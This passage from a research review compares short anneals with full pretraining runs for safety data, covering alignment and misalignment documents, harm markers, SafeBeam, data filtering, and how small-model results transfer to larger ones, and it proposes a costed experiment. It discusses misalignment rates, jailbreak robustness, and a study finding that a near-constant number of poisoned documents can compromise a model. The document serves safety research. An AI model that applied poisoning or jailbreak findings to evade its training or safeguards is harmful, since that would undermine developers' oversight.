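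Tice and colleagues suggest that training on bad behavior early makes it easier for post-training to target. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, and other work suggesting that toxic text helps a model form an internal representation of toxicity. Post-training can then act on that representation.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the evidence. The throughout model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of the anneal, before any post-training and while the model was still training on the same share of misaligned documents. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their setup that would explain the drop. Part of it may have come from learning the multiple-choice format, but this is only a guess.

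The content of the post-training is another difficulty. When the models trained on alignment documents got worse, the researchers blamed a mismatch between the safety examples and the test questions. But if those examples were too different from the questions to preserve good behavior, it is odd that they removed so much bad behavior.

The documents may help explain this. Each one also includes the AI's reasons for rejecting the other action, so after 5.5 billion tokens the model may have become very good at telling aligned actions from misaligned ones. Post-training could then teach it to act as a helpful assistant, and it would be able to pick the answer such an assistant gives.

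This explanation is easy to test on the existing models by asking each one what an aligned AI would choose and what a misaligned AI would choose. The explanation would gain support if the throughout model switched between the two more accurately than the control. Repeating the anneal with 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned documents would show whether a large enough amount also produces the reversal late in training.

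The model trained with the data present throughout pretraining doesn't share a checkpoint with the control, and nobody has measured how much these misalignment rates vary between pretraining runs. The reversal would undermine a common use of anneals, so it is worth checking with a second seed.

### The same tokens, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to matching the dose. They inserted short comments, which they call reflections, into about 10% of their pretraining documents. In each reflection, an AI persona responds in the first person to the text above it, following a constitution (a written statement of values). A language model wrote the reflections, which average 53 tokens and total about 2.7 billion tokens. About half the tokens in the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had judged harmful.

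The main models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. In the early arm, the reflections appear in their documents throughout training. The late arm is identical to the control until the cooldown, so the late arm and the control form a branched anneal. During the late arm's cooldown, the annotated documents appear again, but the training loss covers only the reflections. The early and late arms therefore learn from the same tokens. All the models then had the same post-training.

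The results depend on the test:

- On a four-option test of whether the model follows the constitution, the early arm did clearly better than the control, while the late arm barely improved.
- On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the early arm chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late arm. The late arm was no better than the control.
- On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, both arms beat the control. The late arm was the more robust of the two.

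A team that ran only the late arm would have learned that reflections help against jailbreaks, but would also have concluded that they do little for the model's values, which is wrong when reflections are present from the start. The researchers suspect that recent exposure strengthens refusals, while values need longer to develop. Consistent with this account, models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice first in the dilemmas, whereas the late arm and the controls favored learning and creativity.

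The arms aren't perfectly matched. The late arm concentrates the reflections in a much shorter stretch of training, so they make up a larger share of it. It also reads each annotated document twice, once as ordinary training text and once as context. Neither difference obviously explains why the late arm does so much worse on the dilemmas. If anything, the results of Tice and colleagues suggest that concentrated late documents should have a large effect.

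Differences between the tests probably explain some of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues' documents closely matched their Articles questions, and a model can learn such specific answers late in training. The dilemmas required models to apply general values to situations the reflections hadn't covered. Baines and colleagues found a similar limit when late documents taught their models rules that the fine-tuning didn't demonstrate.

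The benefits of the reflections also depend on post-training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant expresses the same persona as the reflections. When they used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead, the benefits shrank. Their comparison therefore shows what early reflections add when post-training is designed to draw on them. A developer with a standard post-training recipe might see a smaller gap between the early and late arms.

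Another arm trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and then again in the cooldown. It did well on the constitution test and the dilemmas, and was more robust to jailbreaks than the early arm. This suggests that developers needn't choose between early and late data, although this arm trained on every reflection twice and so had double the exposure.

### Starting partway through pretraining

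A developer can also introduce safety data partway through training, which is a middle option between an anneal and a full run. The best evidence on this uses data from Maini, Goyal and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and changed the harmful ones instead of deleting them. A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the danger or give context. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

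The team turned the worst documents, those with scores of 4 and 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. It also turned these conversations into educational articles about why the requests were wrong. In unsafe text, it inserted a special marker at a random 5% of positions so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harmful content.

SafeBeam uses the marker to generate text more safely. It keeps several candidate continuations of an answer. At each step, it discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the marker, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

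Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the finished assistants on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals, and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests for which a model gives a harmful answer. The table shows the effect of each addition to the pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
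|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful documents | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

Training only on safe text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request. Adding the markers and SafeBeam reduced the attack success rate to about 8%.

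The team also tested timing by adding the markers only during instruction fine-tuning. Attack success was then about 30%, compared with 8% when the markers were added earlier. But the 8% is also the result for the full recipe, so the model with early markers was probably also trained on the rewritten documents and refusals. If so, the gap doesn't measure the effect of timing alone.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same data and model size to study the starting point directly. They trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, then introduced the interventions. A fourth model trained only on safe text. The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated its answers:

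| Test | Safest start, standard sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks optimised against each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With standard sampling, which here means choosing each token at random from the ten most probable, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model. Maini and colleagues' result is in the same direction, although Sam and colleagues compared safe text with their interventions and had no arm with unmodified harmful text.

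SafeBeam usually works best with an early start, which makes sense because it relies on the model's association between the marker and harmful text. The last row is an exception that the researchers call surprising. They hypothesize that for standard sampling, a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before safety, but they didn't test this.

They also tested the models with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to separate safe from unsafe text using a model's internal activations. Separation was better the earlier the interventions began, though without the markers the difference was slight. With markers, the model learns to predict them in unsafe text, so training directly encourages it to separate the two kinds of text. But clearer separation didn't reliably mean safer answers. Under standard sampling, models whose interventions began later were often safer.

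The amount of intervention data also varies with timing in this experiment. The model that started the interventions at 0% of pretraining had them for 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a 20% start and 240 billion for a 60% start. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that safety didn't rise steadily with the number of intervention tokens, so the amount can't be the whole explanation.

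The reply rules out that more is always better, but a moderate dose might still work best. Maini and colleagues found that, with the timing unchanged, filling 5% of positions in unsafe text with markers gave lower attack success than filling 3% or 10%. If the interventions as a whole have a similar optimum, a 20% or 60% start could do best because of its dose.

Comparing two models that get the same dose of 240 billion tokens at different points in training would settle this. The existing model got the interventions in the last 40% of training. A new model would get them in the first 40% and safe text afterwards. Training it would take about a quarter of the compute of one of Tice and colleagues' full runs.

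Even the 60% start is much earlier than an anneal. An experimenter could extend the comparison with little extra compute by branching at 90% from the model trained only on safe text and introducing the interventions for the last 60 billion tokens. The original run would be the control. If the resulting model were about as safe as the one from the 60% start, a developer would have good reason to test such data with anneals.

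### What only a full run can measure

For a developer who plans to add documents only at the end, the anneal measures exactly the effect they care about. It may also give a rough estimate of the full-run effect when the documents show the desired behavior in situations like those in the test. On the Articles questions, Tice and colleagues' alignment documents lowered the post-trained misalignment rate in both kinds of run, and the two reductions were within about a factor of two of each other under every prompt. That is close enough to help decide whether a full run is worth trying, but not to predict its result to within a few points.

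O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning because they had not been trained on the filtered text. An anneal from an ordinary checkpoint can't measure this effect, because the model has already read that text. Safe-only pretraining also seems to leave models less able to refuse harmful requests, but a model that switches to safe text only for its anneal has already learned what harmful text looks like. The anneal might therefore make the filter appear harmless, or even helpful, when filtering the full corpus would increase attack success.

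Anneals are also a poor guide to values that take a long time to form. The strongest evidence comes from Minder and colleagues' equal-token comparison, since Sam and colleagues' probe results don't separate timing from dose. If an anneal shows no effect on general values, that is only weak evidence against using the same data throughout pretraining. A small pilot of the full run could miss the advantage too, because the gap between Minder and colleagues' early and late arms on the dilemmas was only about 4 points in a smaller model with 100 billion training tokens.

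It is less clear how well early training protects against later changes. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, alignment documents included throughout pretraining lost less of their effect in post-training than those added late, but did not meaningfully protect the model when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful advice. Baines and colleagues studied only late documents and overrode their effect with fewer than 100,000 tokens of contradictory examples.

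Nobody appears to have run that test on a model that had the documents from the start. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so an outside team could do it without new pretraining by fine-tuning the throughout, anneal and control versions on aligned examples with 2% misaligned ones mixed in. If the throughout model kept its behavior while the anneal model lost it, the anneal would underestimate the value of early documents when post-training data contains mistakes, which is the setting that matters most to a developer.

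## Whether the result holds for larger models and longer runs

The safety anneals with the best controls used models with about 7 billion parameters and ran for about 50 billion tokens, while a developer may be planning a model ten or a hundred times larger. Developers already use small experiments to choose training data for large models. To choose the midtraining data for Beam, Reflection tested each source on smaller models and shorter runs, drawing half the tokens from that source and half from the mix used in its previous large run. This works only if the results transfer to the larger scale. We can't judge whether they do from the difference Meta reported between Llama 3 8B and 405B, because a very low learning rate may explain it.

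### Sign, ranking and size

A small experiment may correctly predict whether a dataset helps at all, which of several datasets helps most, or how much each one helps. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Suppose a team anneals a small and a large model on five sets of alignment documents and measures how far each set lowers the misalignment rate compared with the control:

| Documents | Small model | Large model |
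|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | 5 points |
| B | 16 points | 4 points |
| C | 10 points | 2 points |
| D | 6 points | 1 point |
| E | 2 points | −1 point |

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of datasets and d is the difference between a dataset's two ranks. Here every d is zero, so ρ = 1. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a measure that is easier to interpret. Decision accuracy is the share of all pairs of datasets for which the small model picks the one that does better in the large model. It is 50% for guessing and 100% in this example, because all ten pairs are in the right order.

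Both measures give perfect scores even though the effects in the large model are at most a quarter the size of those in the small model, and document set E makes the large model worse. The team can expose the wrong sign for E by including the control in the ranking, with an effect of zero. E then ranks above the control in the small model but below it in the large one, so 14 of the 15 pairs are correct (93%) and the rank correlation is 0.94. These scores still look excellent, so a team should also report the signs and sizes of the effects.

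### How well small models rank whole corpora

Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They ranked the corpora by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. In about 80% of pairs, the corpus that ranked higher at 150 million parameters also ranked higher at 1 billion. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter model needed about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolating it, but none predicted the better corpus more accurately for the same compute.

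Some of the wrong decisions probably matter little, because scores from repeated runs of a 1-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of up to 2 points, and many pairs of corpora must have been nearly tied. Near ties are likely to be more common for safety data, because adding 1% alignment documents to a model's anneal changes it far less than replacing the whole corpus. The 80% figure may therefore be too optimistic for safety data.

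In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings to keep the comparison fair, but the team that trains the large model will tune the settings for the chosen data. A corpus that loses at one learning rate may win at its own best rate. Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, a well-known web corpus, with a more strictly deduplicated version. In a 125-million-parameter model, DCLM won at one common learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one.

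Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η. The validation loss changes by roughly

−ηg + ½η²c

where g measures how well the update from a dataset matches the direction that lowers the validation loss, and c measures how sharply the loss curves upwards along that update. Suppose dataset A has g = 1.0 and c = 4,000, while dataset B has g = 0.9 and c = 3,000. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ the curvature term is negligible and A lowers the loss more. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, A lowers it by 0.00012 and B by 0.000135, so B wins. The order changes at 2 × 10⁻⁴.

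They therefore suggest training the small models at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, one or two orders of magnitude below normal. This trains the models poorly, but they are needed only to rank the datasets. The researchers tested this in more than 20,000 training runs, using 23 data recipes and three model families with sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the large models separately for each recipe. At standard rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. At the smaller rates it exceeded 0.92, and it rose above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter one. They also prove, for a simplified class of models, that a small enough rate preserves the order the datasets would have in an infinitely wide model.

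Ending at a very low learning rate does not protect anneals from this problem. A linear anneal from 3 × 10⁻⁴ is below 10⁻⁵ for only the last 3% of its steps, which contribute about 0.1% of the sum of its learning rates. Nearly all of the change in the model's weights happens at rates where the ranking of datasets can flip. Running the whole anneal at 10⁻⁵ would avoid this, but the learning rates would then add up to a fifteenth of the normal total, and a small dose of alignment documents might not change the model's behavior measurably.

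Wang, Wu and colleagues trained each model from scratch on one mix and left training with changing mixes to future work, so their correlations don't apply directly to a model already trained on 500 billion tokens. The ranking is probably less likely to flip when two arms share 99% of their data, since both should then have nearly the same best learning rate. The risk is greater in a microanneal where the new source supplies half the tokens. Experimenters can check by rerunning the control and the two best arms at half and at twice the peak learning rate. If the winner changes, they shouldn't rely on the ranking.

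### Where much smaller models fail

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) report more encouraging results in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of different sizes on ten training sets and compared their losses on six test sets. Ranking the training sets by loss generally gave closely matching orders for models of 57 million and 760 million parameters, although each smaller model used 175 times less compute.

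This only partly conflicts with the previous result, because agreement depends on how different the candidates are. Six of the ten training sets came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and training almost any model on Wikipedia gives noticeably different results from training it on ordinary web pages. But several of the 23 recipes differed only in how strictly the researchers removed duplicates or in the mix of two kinds of web text. Most choices between safety datasets are more like the choice between these similar recipes.

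Models of 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less compute than the largest, predicted results well on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and TriviaQA, which asks for facts. TriviaQA is the closest of the six to a test of hazardous knowledge. A very small model can store few rare facts, so its loss may be a poor predictor of which corpus would teach those facts to a larger model.

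Picking individual documents was harder than ranking whole training sets. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to estimate which documents would help a 760-million-parameter model, then trained it on the selection. Every selection beat random text, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. A team that uses a small model to decide which alignment documents to keep should therefore not expect the method to work across the 175-fold gap.

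How well small models predict the rankings of larger ones also depends on the measure. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, ranked 55 mixes of the same seven sources with models of several sizes. Models of 70 million parameters predicted how 510-million-parameter models would rank the mixes by loss on general web text. Their predictions were much worse when a pair of mixes counted as correct only if the small model ordered it correctly on all three combined losses: one for the training sources, one for questions from other tests, and one for both.

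Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a small model orders 90% of pairs correctly on each of three independent measures, it gets all three right for only 73%. But the models were also tiny. Only 2.6 million of the 70 million parameters were outside the embeddings, the tables that represent individual tokens.

A safety decision nearly always has more than one criterion. For example, a filter should lower hazardous knowledge without lowering general ability. Belenki and colleagues didn't study safety criteria. A team that cares about both hazardous knowledge and general ability should check decision accuracy on the two together, because a method that predicts general loss well could still often be wrong about hazardous knowledge.

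### Tests with branches and anneals

The studies above trained their models from scratch. In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) used branches instead. At each of two sizes, they trained a shared starting model on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, then continued training from it on different combinations of scientific fields. Across 14 combinations, the prediction error of the 130-million-parameter branches on outside text correlated at 0.91 with that of the 1.1-billion-parameter branches. On single collections of that text, the correlation was as low as 0.74.

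This is encouraging for branching at two sizes, but the smaller models were used to predict only how well the larger ones fit various kinds of text, and the larger ones were still small. Na and colleagues warn that the pattern may weaken at 7 billion parameters or more. They also don't know how much shared training the branches need before the split.

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct check of annealing against training from scratch. To compare the web corpus FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational value, they annealed a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, 30% of which came from the corpus under test. They also trained new models of the same size on 100 billion tokens of each corpus. The two methods showed similar trends, and the anneal took 110 processor hours instead of 1,200.

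Agreement on one pair of corpora is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance half the time. The ranking from a full run can also change with the run's length. In training from scratch, FineWeb-Edu did better than FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, after 8 billion tokens. After 380 billion, FineWeb did better on HellaSwag and two other tests. An anneal that agreed with the shorter run on HellaSwag would disagree with the longer one, so the comparison needs a stated run length, preferably the one the developer plans to use.

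The length of the anneal can also reverse the ranking of two data sources. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) annealed one 7-billion-parameter model in runs of 2 to 75 billion tokens. Each source made up 10% of the mix, with no repetition, and they compared each run with an unchanged anneal of the same length. On medical questions, web pages rewritten by a language model beat medical pages picked by a classifier in short anneals but lost to them in longer ones.

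They suspect the rewritten pages did worse because they were less varied, so each extra billion tokens added less. The result rests on one seed per source, and the short anneals were noisy, but the explanation is plausible and relevant to alignment documents. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents have nearly the same content because they come from the same questions. Documents like these might do better than a more varied set in a short microanneal but worse at the dose a developer would use.

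Ostapenko and colleagues recommend fitting a curve to several anneal lengths instead of using just one. For a safety dataset, anneals of 2, 8 and 32 billion tokens would take 42 billion tokens in total, fewer than a single 50-billion-token anneal. Control runs at the same lengths would double that, but every dataset in the comparison could share them.

### Why safety results may transfer less well

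In one study of data filtering, the ranking of methods held across model sizes, but the effect grew. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical text, as a stand-in for hazardous text, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents at every size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. With token filtering, the fraction was 1/7,000. Both methods had smaller effects in smaller models, so a small experiment would have identified the better method but understated its benefit.

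This trend appeared only in prediction error. Even the unfiltered smaller models did too poorly on medical exams to show whether a filter had worked, so a team that scored its small models only on exam accuracy would have found no effect at most sizes. The researchers chose medicine because they couldn't afford models large enough to measure dangerous capabilities.

A small model that scores near chance can still be informative if the team looks at probabilities instead of counting right answers. On HellaSwag, the losses of Khaddaj and colleagues' small models tracked those of the large ones even when the small models scored no better than chance. On two coding tests, Magnusson and colleagues' small models were almost useless for choosing between corpora until the measure was changed to the probability of the correct answer, which raised decision accuracy to about 80%. The same change didn't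 help on two mathematics tests. Teams can record the probability of the misaligned option in the same way, but they would have to check whether it predicts what a larger model does.

Behavior that takes several steps is harder to predict. Suppose a model acts well in a task only if it makes five good decisions in a row, and a dataset makes each decision 5 percentage points more likely to be good. If a small model's chance of making each decision well rises from 50% to 55%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 3% to 5%. If a large model's chance rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises from 59% to 77%. The small model's improvement would probably be too small to distinguish from noise.

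Some effects may also appear only above a certain model size. Baines and colleagues found clear resistance to contradictory fine-tuning examples in only one model, which had about 110 billion parameters. A microanneal on a 1-billion-parameter model would presumably not have shown it.

### Number or share of documents

How well a result transfers to a longer run also depends on whether the number of documents or their share of the data determines the effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to compromise a model stayed nearly the same as models and datasets grew.

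If hazardous knowledge works the same way, a small test can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a filter catches 98% of hazardous documents. In an anneal with 10,000 of them, it misses 200, which may be too few for the model to learn much. In a corpus with 10 million, it misses 200,000, and a model might learn a great deal from those even though the share of hazardous text is the same.

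For added documents, whether the effect depends on the number of tokens or their share of the training data mostly affects how much synthetic text a developer needs. If it depends on the number, the 500 million tokens in Tice and colleagues' anneal might be enough for a run of 15 trillion tokens, and would cost $250 at the price they paid. If it depends on the share, keeping it at 1% would take 150 billion tokens and cost $75,000 at the same price.

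The stronger effect of Tice and colleagues' extra stage suggests that the share matters as well. Alignment documents are also meant to change behavior broadly, and the poisoning result may not extend to that. Three anneals from one checkpoint would help to separate the explanations:

| Anneal length | Alignment documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 50 million tokens | 1% |
| 50 billion tokens | 50 million tokens | 0.1% |
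| 50 billion tokens | 500 million tokens | 1% |

Each length has an unchanged control for comparison. Similar effects in the two anneals with 50 million tokens of safety data would suggest that the effect depends on the number of those tokens, while similar effects in the two with a 1% share would suggest that it depends on their share of the mix. The five anneals use 160 billion tokens in total.

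### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody appears to have compared anneals and full runs across several safety datasets and model sizes. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a partial template. It trained models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, then switched at different points to one of five other mixes (code, mathematics, instructions, general knowledge or better web text). It compared each model with a control that continued on web text for the same number of tokens. A safety version would need different data, larger models, and full runs to check the results against.

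Six changes to the data would make a reasonable set: two filters for hazardous biology, one set of rewritten hazardous documents, alignment documents that show good decisions, alignment documents that only state principles, and documents about misaligned AI. The last is worth including because Tice and colleagues' results suggest that its effect changes sign between an anneal and a full run, so a method that predicts only the easy cases would fail on it.

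With the control, that makes seven arms. The team would train one stable run of 500 billion tokens at 1 billion parameters and another at 7 billion, then branch from each after 250 and 500 billion tokens. Every anneal would last 50 billion tokens, so the number and share of documents would be the same for both model sizes. With three seeds per arm at each branch point, the team would run 42 anneals per model size.

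Each full run would use 550 billion tokens, to match the later branch point. At 1 billion parameters, the team could run every change twice. At 7 billion, it could run three of the changes twice each: one filter, the documents that show good decisions, and the documents about misaligned AI. It should choose these before seeing any results, since picking the changes that did best in the anneals would make their effects look too large. One control run at each size would need no extra training, because the stable run followed by an unchanged anneal is already a full run. The second control would use a new seed.

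In the full runs, each added set would have the same number of tokens as in the anneals, spread over the whole run. Its share would therefore fall from 1% to about 0.09%. One more run at 1 billion parameters, with the share kept at 1%, would show how much the lower share affects the result.

The budget uses the earlier cost formula and adds the full runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues needed 12 H100 hours per billion tokens for their 1-billion-parameter model. Tice and colleagues' estimate for a 6.9-billion-parameter model works out to about 36 H100 hours per billion tokens, including post-training.

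| Part | Training tokens | H100 hours | Cost at $1.75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B: stable run | 500 billion | 6,000 | $10,500 |
| 1B: 42 anneals | 2,100 billion | 25,200 | $44,100 |
| 1B: 14 full runs | 7,700 billion | 92,400 | $161,700 |
| 7B: stable run | 500 billion | 18,200 | $31,800 |
| 7B: 42 anneals | 2,100 billion | 76,400 | $133,600 |
| 7B: 7 full runs | 3,850 billion | 140,000 | $245,000 |
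| Total | 16,750 billion | 358,200 | $626,700 |

That is a lot of compute for a university group, but less than half of the 820,000 H100 hours that Magnusson and colleagues used for DataDecide. The full runs account for about two thirds of the compute, and the experiment requires them.

All the models would get the same post-training and the same tests of hazardous knowledge, behavior and general ability. Comparing anneals with full runs at one size would measure the effect of timing, and comparing anneals at the two sizes would measure the effect of size. The comparison closest to a developer's real decision is between anneals at 1 billion parameters and full runs at 7 billion. For each comparison, the team would report decision accuracy with the control included, the number of wrong signs, and the ratio between the two effects.

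Seven arms give 21 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 17 points even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't. Testing more datasets at 1 billion parameters would narrow that margin. Each added dataset needs six anneals and two full runs, which cost about $29,000 in total. The team should also compare the two sets of full runs with each other. If the rankings from the two seeds agree on only 85% of pairs, an anneal that reaches 80% is about as accurate as anyone could expect.

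The best final test would be for the team to publish predictions for a larger model in advance, giving the sign and approximate size of the effect it expects from two or three of the changes. A developer already training a 70-billion-parameter model could then run the anneals from one of its checkpoints. At 50 billion tokens, each anneal would cost about $32,000 if compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. This would test whether the anneal results hold for a larger model, but a matching full run would still cost ten times as much as one at 7 billion parameters.
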